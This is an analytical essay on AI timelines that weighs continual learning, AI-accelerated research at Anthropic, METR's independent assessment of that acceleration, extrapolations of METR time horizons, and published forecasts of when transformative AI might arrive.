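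Patel argues that systems which learn worse than a child are unlikely to solve continual learning. This is a good objection if a laboratory is staffed only by AI, but it is weaker if people work alongside the models, because the people can remember what earlier projects taught them while the models do most of the coding and testing. Research in such a laboratory could speed up a great deal before any model learns on the job.

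### Adapting to a job and learning a new skill

Vladimir Nesov, whose hardware forecasts appeared earlier, thinks continual learning could mean either that a model adapts to its job after release or that it sets up RL for itself on any skill it lacks. In his account, pretraining gives a model broad but shallow ability, while RL gives it deep, creative ability in narrow skills that people chose and prepared in advance. A model that adapts to its job might stay at the shallow level. It could still be valuable enough to displace many workers and help pay for the next data centres, but he doesn't expect it to bring AGI forward into 2026–2028. A model that could set up its own RL would be a much bigger step.

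The invoice agent from earlier adapts when it learns that one supplier's bills need a second signature. To set up its own RL, it would have to notice that it handles late payers badly, build simulated customers and a scorer, practise thousands of times, and return to work with the new skill. Engineers at AI labs now do this work one skill at a time, so the more powerful kind of continual learning is a form of automated AI research.

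There are early signs of AI systems doing AI research. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold*, reports that GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of a Qwen model and raised its accuracy on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. But a mathematics test comes with correct answers. An agent practising how to deal with late payers would have to create its own scorer, and a bad scorer would reinforce the wrong behaviour.

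### What the loop needs to sustain itself

Kokotajlo describes a loop in which AI does part of the research, the research yields better methods for building AI, and the better AI does more of the research. In the full version, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and builds its successor without human help.

The loop can speed research up without sustaining itself, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A simple model shows what has to hold:

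speed of progress ∝ L^a × C^(1−a) × S^(−b)

L is research labour by people and AI, C is the compute available for experiments, and S is the quality of existing methods. The exponent a sets how much labour matters compared with experiments, and b sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If C stays fixed and L grows in proportion to S, the speed is proportional to S^(a−b), so progress keeps accelerating only if a is larger than b.

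With a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, if the first doubling of S takes 12 months, the next two take 10.4 and 9.1 months. With b = 0.7, they take 13.8 and 15.8 months, and the loop gradually slows. More experiment compute speeds up the loop in both cases, so it would also slow if data centres stopped growing quickly around 2029.

The formula may be too optimistic, because it lets extra labour make up for missing experiments. Suppose a project takes six weeks of thinking and coding and four weeks of waiting for training runs. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 weeks instead of ten, and speeding up that work further can't bring the total below four.

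### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic has published more about this than its competitors. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it said that Claude had written over 80% of the company's merged code in May. According to Linford, Claude was writing over 90% of the company's new code by November.

The share of code is a poor measure of research speed, since a company can produce far more code without getting much more done. Linford's newsletter also reports that Meta's agents wrote 220% more code while the company shipped only 36% more features. Thomas Kwa of METR tries to estimate researchers' speed from the amount of code instead. If half of their work wasn't coding and that half didn't speed up, they could at most double their useful code, however fast the coding became. A larger rise in code means either that the other work has sped up too or that much of the new code is of little use.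 Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. A reader replied that easier coding had let people test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does it from start to finish under human supervision. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put this share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. It used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason to treat the exact figure with caution.

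Neither share measures how fast the models improve, but Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold based on that speed. Cotra (2026) explains its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic.

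Anthropic's estimates approached this threshold during 2026. Its August risk report, quoted by Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". In September, Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration, and that month's technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. The report on a later model, Haiku 5.5, estimated 1.7 times.

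In early November, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its stock-market listing. In the new version, which Zvi quotes, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expected from its next models.

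In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi reads Anthropic's October prospectus as making "closing the loop" the core of the business plan. A company selling shares has a reason to describe its technology as improving fast, but a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, as Tech Trenches' otherwise hostile *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. A check from outside the company was more useful.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

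METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave METR's researchers benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and methods, and about 15 interviews with staff.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the result that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

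The estimate is higher than the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer internal models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. METR also recalculated the number behind Anthropic's August statement and got 1.97, according to Rodriguez. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

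Faster AI progress doesn't prove that AI caused the speedup. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which human researchers developed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, and attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, though it calls that estimate very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

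Readers can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the removal in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing what drives the acceleration would give other developers a roadmap. That may be a good reason, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement.

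### How solid the doubling is

The speedup estimated from public evidence depends a lot on how one draws the trend. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different analyses of the benchmarks put progress at 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. Anthropic's own analysis of Mythos Preview in April shows how much the starting point matters. Growth had risen 1.86-fold if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, but 4.28-fold if it began with Opus 4.6.

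Toby Ord objects that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, he estimates an acceleration of only 1.4 times, according to Rodriguez. Ord's objection is compatible with METR's finding about compute, since a company's training compute can grow at a steady average rate even if the amount used for its models rises in large steps. It also fits the evidence that pretraining started to improve frontier models again in late 2025.

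Adding other laboratories' models also lowers the estimate to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic was partly catching up with competitors or because its older models were less tuned to the benchmarks. The best public score on Epoch's own index has risen only slightly faster than its earlier trend. That comparison leaves out Anthropic's newest internal models, so it doesn't rule out a recent acceleration inside the company.

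Rodriguez relays a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who points out that the benchmarks are only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, and not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Anthropic's research has very probably sped up, and AI is probably an important cause, but the public evidence supports a speedup of about 1.4 times almost as well as a doubling.

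### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra argues that if the overall pace of progress doubles, researchers must have sped up by much more than that. If half of progress comes from more training compute and half from better methods, and compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If methods initially supplied two-thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

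Researchers also need experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally (a = 0.5 in the formula above). Labour then has to rise by the square of the speed-up in methods, so making methods improve three times as fast takes about nine times the labour. She allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to roughly ten times because months of faster research have used up some of the easier ideas.

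The result depends heavily on the value she assumes for a. Tripling the speed of methods takes 5.2 times the labour if a = 2/3, but 27 times if a = 1/3.

Cotra notes that the tenfold figure matches estimates from Anthropic's staff, who said in informal polls in October that the latest internal model let them work about 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual's gain isn't the same as a whole company's. The match therefore adds little support for the tenfold figure. Anyone who doubts that research labour has increased tenfold has a reason to doubt that AI has doubled the pace.

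### Whether the sceptics have been overtaken

Two analyses from September 2026 were more cautious. Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

METR's findings partly supersede Naam's argument. They make it hard to argue that AI isn't speeding up research at any leading laboratory, and they draw on models that outsiders couldn't see in September. But Naam was discussing OpenAI, and METR studied only Anthropic. Scores on whole research tasks can also stay flat while people who use AI for parts of those tasks do research faster. METR found that most of the gains came from this kind of assistance, and it found only some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

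Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion holds up better, because the pace can increase without a self-sustaining loop. Anthropic's pace could double once, as its staff learned to use capable coding agents, and then stay at that level. For the loop to sustain itself, each improvement in AI would have to increase the pace by more than the growing difficulty of research reduces it. One change in a trend over a year can't show whether that is happening.

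METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, compute and data, and saw no significant one that would stop further progress within 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view changed several times during the study. This finding weakens the case for an early slowdown but doesn't show that acceleration will continue. In a 30 November essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to in the near future.

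People may slow the loop deliberately. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. If such models arrive about every six weeks, as the three internal ones roughly did, the wait would take up a third of the time before each model's successor appears. The overall pace would slow by less than a third, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders could verify either promise.

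### Which path gains more

Automated research should help scaling more than it helps improvement from real-world feedback, because a laboratory can test most ideas for pretraining and RL inside its own data centre. AI can also build RL environments, which would ease the shortage of environments that Redwood Research expected to limit RL.

The next table assumes that each attempt to improve a model takes five days of research work and that AI cuts this to half a day. The waiting times are illustrative.

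| What the researcher waits for | Wait | Cycle before | Cycle with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small training experiment | 1 day | 6 days | 1.5 days | 4.0 times |
| An A/B test in a popular product | 3 days | 8 days | 3.5 days | 2.3 times |
| A quarter's business results | 90 days | 95 days | 90.5 days | 1.05 times |
| A court's verdict | 365 days | 370 days | 365.5 days | 1.01 times |

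A laboratory can run many slow tests at once, but it has to wait for the first results before it can design the next round. Jobs with slow real-world feedback therefore gain least from automated AI research. One reader asked Kokotajlo whether code and synthetic data would be enough to automate the development of self-driving construction trucks, given how sparse the real data are. Faster programming doesn't make unusual situations on building sites happen any sooner.

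Learning from deployment could still gain a lot if automated researchers found a way to learn from far fewer examples. In the earlier model of rare failures with s = 2, a method that needs a thousandth as many examples would cut the failure rate about 32-fold. If use triples every year, growth in use alone would take more than six years to achieve the same cut. So Kokotajlo could be right that a method that would otherwise arrive in 2032 will come years early. Learning from deployment would then improve suddenly because of work done in a data centre.

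Even that method would need results to learn from. An AI salesperson that learns from five lost contracts instead of 1,600 still has to wait for five customers to decide. METR's doubling gives little guidance about such work, because the index behind it covers tasks whose results are easy to check.

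## Working out dates for transformative AI under each trajectory

To estimate a date for transformative AI, a forecaster has to choose a definition, a measure of progress towards it, a starting value, a growth rate, and the year when growth in inputs slows. These choices produce a single date, which the forecaster then has to widen into a range because every measure leaves out something that matters.

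### The calculation

METR's time horizon is a convenient measure because its unit is hours of skilled human work. If the horizon is h₀ at time t₀ and doubles every d months, it reaches H at time

T = t₀ + d × log₂(H / h₀)

METR put the horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in March 2026. A full-time work-month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours, and a work-year is about 2,000 hours, which is about 7 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches a work-month after 13.5 months, at the end of April 2027.

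| Doubling time | Work-month (167 hours) | Work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | April 2027 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | March 2028 | April 2030 |
| 7 months, then 21 months from 2030 | March 2028 | October 2030 |
| 12 months | August 2029 | March 2033 |

The 89-day figure is METR's estimate for the period since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives roughly four months, and METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025 was seven months. All three come from years when most progress came from scaling, so they describe the scaling trajectory.

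Nobody has measured a rate for the deployment trajectory, so the 12-month doubling time is an assumption, though it corresponds to a plausible growth in use. If a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work, it has to halve that chance to double its horizon. Under the long-tail formula with s = 2, halving the chance takes four times the total use. The horizon would double every 12 months if total use quadrupled every year, and every 15 months if it tripled.

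If scaling supplies three doublings a year and real use adds a fourth, the horizon on the combined trajectory doubles every three months, almost the same as in the 89-day row.

The row with two rates assumes that training compute grows 3.5-fold a year until the start of 2030 and 1.5-fold a year after that. If capability depended only on compute, each doubling would then take about three times as long. The slowdown delays the date when the horizon reaches a work-year by only six months, because the horizon is already close to that length by the end of 2029. It wouldn't affect the 89-day and four-month rows.

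Projections that leave out a slowdown can give absurd results. Twyman's *Daily AI Report from D.C.* describes how the podcaster Rob Wiblin extended Anthropic's recent revenue growth and found that the company's revenue would equal the output of the whole world in early 2028.

The starting value is also uncertain. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, a difference of 15 months if the horizon doubles every four months and almost four years if it doubles every 12.

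The same uncertainty affects the growth rate. Lee gives a horizon of 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. Reaching 12 hours with Opus 4.6 in February 2026 required 4.2 doublings in 14 months, or one every 3.4 months. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, the doubling time was 4.8 months, and if it was 66 hours, the doubling time was 2.1 months.

Some doublings may also be easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A trend line that starts with GPT-4 includes this easy stretch and may overstate future growth. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, which gives some support for extrapolating from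 o1 onwards, at least up to the length of the longest tasks in the data.

METR introduced revised tests in November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Using a newer measurement in the formula means changing both the starting value and its date. For example, a horizon of 64 hours in November 2026 would leave the four-month row unchanged.

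### What a long horizon leaves out

Patel's tax milestone shows why these dates are not yet dates for transformative AI. The work takes a competent manager a week, or about 40 hours. That is 1.3 doublings from 16 hours, so at one doubling every four months, models should have reached it in August 2026. But in September the best agents completed only about 40% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which take a person a median of 1.6 hours.

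METR measures its horizon mostly on software tasks, and the horizon for operating ordinary office programs is evidently much shorter. Suppose it was one hour in September 2026. If it doubles every four months, it reaches 40 hours in June 2028, within the year Patel gave. If it doubles every seven months, it gets there in October 2029. The agreement with Patel depends on the one-hour guess, but the exercise shows how much a date can change when the horizon is measured on the wrong kind of work.

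A one-hour horizon is one-sixteenth of METR's figure, so a forecaster who cares about ordinary office work might add four doublings to every row.

| Doubling time | Work-month, four doublings later | Work-year, four doublings later |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2028 | November 2028 |
| 4 months | August 2028 | November 2029 |
| 7 months | July 2030 | August 2032 |
| 7 months, then 21 months from 2030 | July 2031 | October 2037 |
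| 12 months | August 2033 | March 2037 |

In the seven-month row, the 2030 slowdown delays the work-year by five years, to slightly later than a steady 12-month rate would reach it. If learning from deployment added one doubling a year to the slowed rate from 2030, the date would move from October 2037 to November 2032. Learning from deployment therefore matters most if the target is hard and scaling slows before models reach it.

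Models also need to become more reliable, since few employers would accept one that fails half the time. If the chance of failure per hour is constant, a model that completes 16-hour tasks 50% of the time would complete tasks of about 5 hours 80% of the time, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Reaching 99% on 16-hour tasks would take about six more doublings of the time horizon, or two years if it doubles every four months.

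METR's original tasks were also tidier than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledges: a program can score every task, the model doesn't have to deal with other agents, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes rarely have severe consequences. Lee adds that workers often have to decide what the task is, and may disagree about whether somebody did it well.

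The November update tested some of this directly. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and said the poor results didn't surprise him. Two kinds of task are a small sample, but designing evaluations is part of AI research, so the result matters even for forecasts that depend on automating that research.

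In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that OpenAI's and Google's records of their internal AI use show much shorter task lengths than METR's chart or the *AI 2027* scenario would suggest. At 80% success, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either predicted. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, but his finding is a good reason to take the later table more seriously than the earlier one.

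It isn't clear which horizon a forecaster should aim for. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they don't know what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies instead.

Adoption adds a further delay under the scaling trajectory. The growth rate under the deployment trajectory already includes most of that delay, so adding the same delay to both would make the deployment trajectory look slower than it is.

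### What the forecasters assume

Published forecasts differ in their dates and in what they assume about the two paths. Two organisations update theirs regularly. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, published *AI 2027*. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), and published its latest figures in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

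| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Median or closest equivalent | What drives progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | AI does a small firm's taxes from start to finish | 2028 | Better computer use |
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns on the job like a person | 2032 | A new way for models to learn |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | The same | End of 2028 | Automated AI research |
| Greenblatt | June 2025 | Drastic change | About 2032 | Scaling and many partial fixes for poor learning |
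| Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | About 2035 | Slow gains in reliability |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AGI | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | No single assumption |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI replaces human AI researchers | 2027 | Automated AI research |

Patel based his dates on how long past advances took. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared AI models' computer use at the time with GPT-2, and getting from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken four years. Models had far less data for computer use than for language, but he thought the industry's greater computing power and larger number of researchers might make up for that. He saw no obvious way to make models learn continuously, but he allowed seven years for it because GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier.

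Patel also expects the yearly chance of AGI to fall sharply once compute stops growing quickly around 2030, and summarises his view as "this decade or bust". As an illustration, if the chance of AGI is 10% in every year from 2026, the median is mid-2032, and there is a 75% chance of AGI by early 2039. If the yearly chance drops to 3% from 2031, the median moves only to mid-2036, but the chance of AGI doesn't reach 75% until 2059. Someone with this view can therefore think AGI in 2029 quite likely and still expect a fairly normal world in the 2040s if it hasn't arrived by then.

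Greenblatt gives the same date as Patel but expects AI research to be fully automated before models match the best human learners. If nobody has solved continual learning by 2032, Patel's forecast will have failed, while Greenblatt's could still come true.

Nesov doesn't expect continual learning alone to bring AGI forward into 2026–2028, but thinks new methods may become possible after about 2029–2031, when the next level of computing power becomes available. One is to let a model reason before it predicts each next word of ordinary text, and reward it for good predictions. This would combine the depth of RL with the breadth of pretraining, but would take far more compute per word than pretraining. Critics reply that a larger model trained in the ordinary way would predict the next word more efficiently.

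The gap between the Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 and the AI Futures Project's date of 2027 is too large for differing definitions to explain. The Institute counts an AI as AGI if it does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI Futures Project also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will meet a harder standard, beating top experts at virtually every task, before 2028.

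The Institute's 2050 date overstates its panel's confidence because it assumes that AGI will arrive before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. The overall median is later than 2050, at the year by which 62.5% of the conditional probability has accumulated. But the Institute surveyed the panel before METR reported on Anthropic, and says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

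### How the forecasts have moved

Kokotajlo's dates have moved in both directions. In June 2025, his median for an intelligence explosion was 2028, a year later than his median while writing *AI 2027*. He later gave late 2029 as his date for the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for software. By the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he had changed that date to mid-2028.

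METR's report on Anthropic caused a much larger change. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. The group thinks METR's findings imply that speedup. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all of the group's forecasters say that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A company with such a system would rather have only the AI than only the world's best human researchers.

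The group tried several methods, which mostly gave dates within about a year and a half of each other:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's judgement about which experiments to run gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the growing share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out gives late 2027.
- Extending the speedups that Anthropic's staff report gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of its own model that match METR's speedup gives February 2027.

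These dates are less independent than they look, because nearly all of them depend on recent data from one company. Some could also be too late, since simple trend lines leave out the extra speed from further automation. But if the true acceleration at Anthropic is closer to 1.4-fold, which is also consistent with the public evidence, the model run that gave February 2027 no longer has a basis. The staff estimates are weak evidence too. The Indian Express reports that the average self-reported gain rose from about 6-fold to 12-fold within a few months, and extrapolating from informal polls carries any exaggeration forward.

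In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reports that Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months. Zvi also lists Patel among those who reconsidered their timelines after the report.

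Karpathy's tone seems to have changed more than his timeline for AGI. He told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Twyman recounts that by December, new coding agents had impressed Karpathy so much that he compared their effect on programming to a magnitude 9 earthquake. A programmer can believe that agents are transforming his profession and still expect AGI to take ten years.

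### Forecasts that have come due

Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved in a satisfying way in 2026. That forecast has very probably failed, since no developer had publicly shown such a solution by early December, but people could disagree about what counts as "satisfying", and Anthropic may have unpublished methods. Transformer reports that Douglas also predicted robotics would start working much faster than people expected, which is too vague to grade.

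His forecast with Trenton Bricken that an AI would handle people's taxes by the end of 2026 is failing more clearly. Patel doubted the forecast and was right about the date. One of Patel's reasons, that longer tasks would slow down training, has held up less well, since the time horizons METR measures grew quickly after he wrote it.

Forecasts based on METR's original trend were too slow. A doubling every seven months from o1's 40 minutes would have given a time horizon of about three hours in March 2026, but METR measured at least 16 hours. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* used METR's 2025 study as evidence against the most aggressive AGI forecasts. That was reasonable at the time, since at the old rate AI would have reached a horizon of one work-month in August 2029. The essay's other point, that test scores are a poor guide to real-world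 usefulness, has held up better.

Several forecasters also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. Zvi notes that Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic.

*AI 2027* has a mixed record. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, the speedup from AI is five months ahead of their scenario. But Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing that the scenario was much too optimistic about the length of real research tasks that AI can complete.

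Forecasters have tended to expect AI to handle messy, real-world work too early, and to underestimate its progress on checkable tasks and its use in research. This is a reason to lean towards the later dates if transformative AI is defined by ordinary office work, and towards the earlier ones if it is defined by automated AI research.

### Whether a missing method would cause a long delay

Forecasts that put AGI far off often assume that today's methods can't reach it and that someone will first have to invent a new one. The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that needing a new method would delay AI by much. He thinks the labs are content to scale because scaling still works. If it stopped working, they could all use their researchers and computing power to look for a better method, and they would probably find one if it exists.

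The length of the delay depends on how much extra effort speeds up the search. Suppose a missing method would take ten years to find at the present level of effort, and the laboratories increase that effort tenfold. They would find it in one year if the speed of the search rises in proportion to effort, or in about three if it rises only with the square root of effort. Both are much shorter than ten years, which supports Alexander's view.

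His argument also depends on continued funding. The laboratories can afford large research staffs partly because investors expect rapid progress, and a long stall could lead them to withdraw. If effort halved instead of growing tenfold, the same search would take 20 years, or 14 under the square-root rule.

Some problems also remain hard despite more effort. People have worked on continual learning for decades, and Steven Byrnes doubts that developers can turn a language model into a true continual learner. If he is right, the data centres would still be useful for whatever replaces language models, but much of the experience with language models might not be. Alexander's readers also raise a commercial obstacle. If each company's copy of a model learns separately, it has to start again whenever the developer releases a new base model, so laboratories have little reason to offer such learning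 while they replace their models every few months. This partly supports Alexander, because it suggests that the laboratories have not yet tried as hard as they could.

Alexander seems right that a new method need not add decades. The history of reasoning models suggests that each major discovery adds a few years. The writer Steve Newman counted only one such breakthrough in the roughly two years between GPT-4 and o3. If AGI needs three more and they come one at a time at that rate, the search would take about six years. Automated research could shorten this considerably, while a fall in investment could make it much longer.

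### Signs to watch

Newman made that count in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025. He defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, and describes a slow and a fast scenario.

In the slow trajectory, simple scaling falters and reasoning models improve mainly on self-contained problems with clear answers. Agents keep disappointing people, and further progress depends on breakthroughs that come once every few years. By 2035, AI is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, but it hasn't drastically changed the world. In the fast trajectory, AI-generated data replaces scarce human data, AI does most AI research, and new methods let models keep useful notes and learn continuously. Even then, Newman found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without unusual luck.

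He expected the fast path to bring major progress on many of his signs in 2025 and on nearly all in 2026. Some of these signs have clearly appeared. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier. The best score on the original version was about 5% in July 2025. Spending on data centres has kept growing, and larger base models have brought gains again, though later than he hoped. But there has been no public breakthrough in continuous learning, and METR's tests suggest that progress has carried over only partly to work without clear answers. By his own standard, progress so far falls between his two scenarios.

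The speed of AI research is harder to interpret. In Newman's slow scenario, AI makes the search for breakthroughs only about twice as fast. METR's result is also a doubling, but of the overall pace of progress, which probably requires a much larger speedup in researchers' work.

Future evidence would point to one trajectory or another in different ways:

- Under the scaling trajectory, larger base models keep reaching lower losses, and horizons keep doubling at least every seven months on METR's longer tasks. Models also start to design evaluations that METR's staff find useful, without having trained on those people's work.
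- Under the deployment trajectory, an AI that has worked at a company for six months clearly beats a fresh copy of the same model, even when the copy can read all the company's documents and notes. Developers report gains from use that continue from one quarter to the next, and offer discounts in return for permission to train on customers' sessions.
- Under the combined trajectory, developers update their best models every week or every day with data from real work while compute also keeps growing. Kokotajlo says *AI 2027* has a crude version of this in early 2027 and a better one by the middle of that year.

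It will take a long time to tell these trajectories apart from time horizons alone. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the time horizon would reach 128 hours in March 2027 if it doubled every four months, 52 hours if it doubled every seven, and 32 hours if it doubled every 12. The upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was 13 times the lower end, and the four-month and seven-month projections would take almost three years to differ by that much. A faster test would be for a company to compare its experienced AI with a fresh copy, which it could do in six months.
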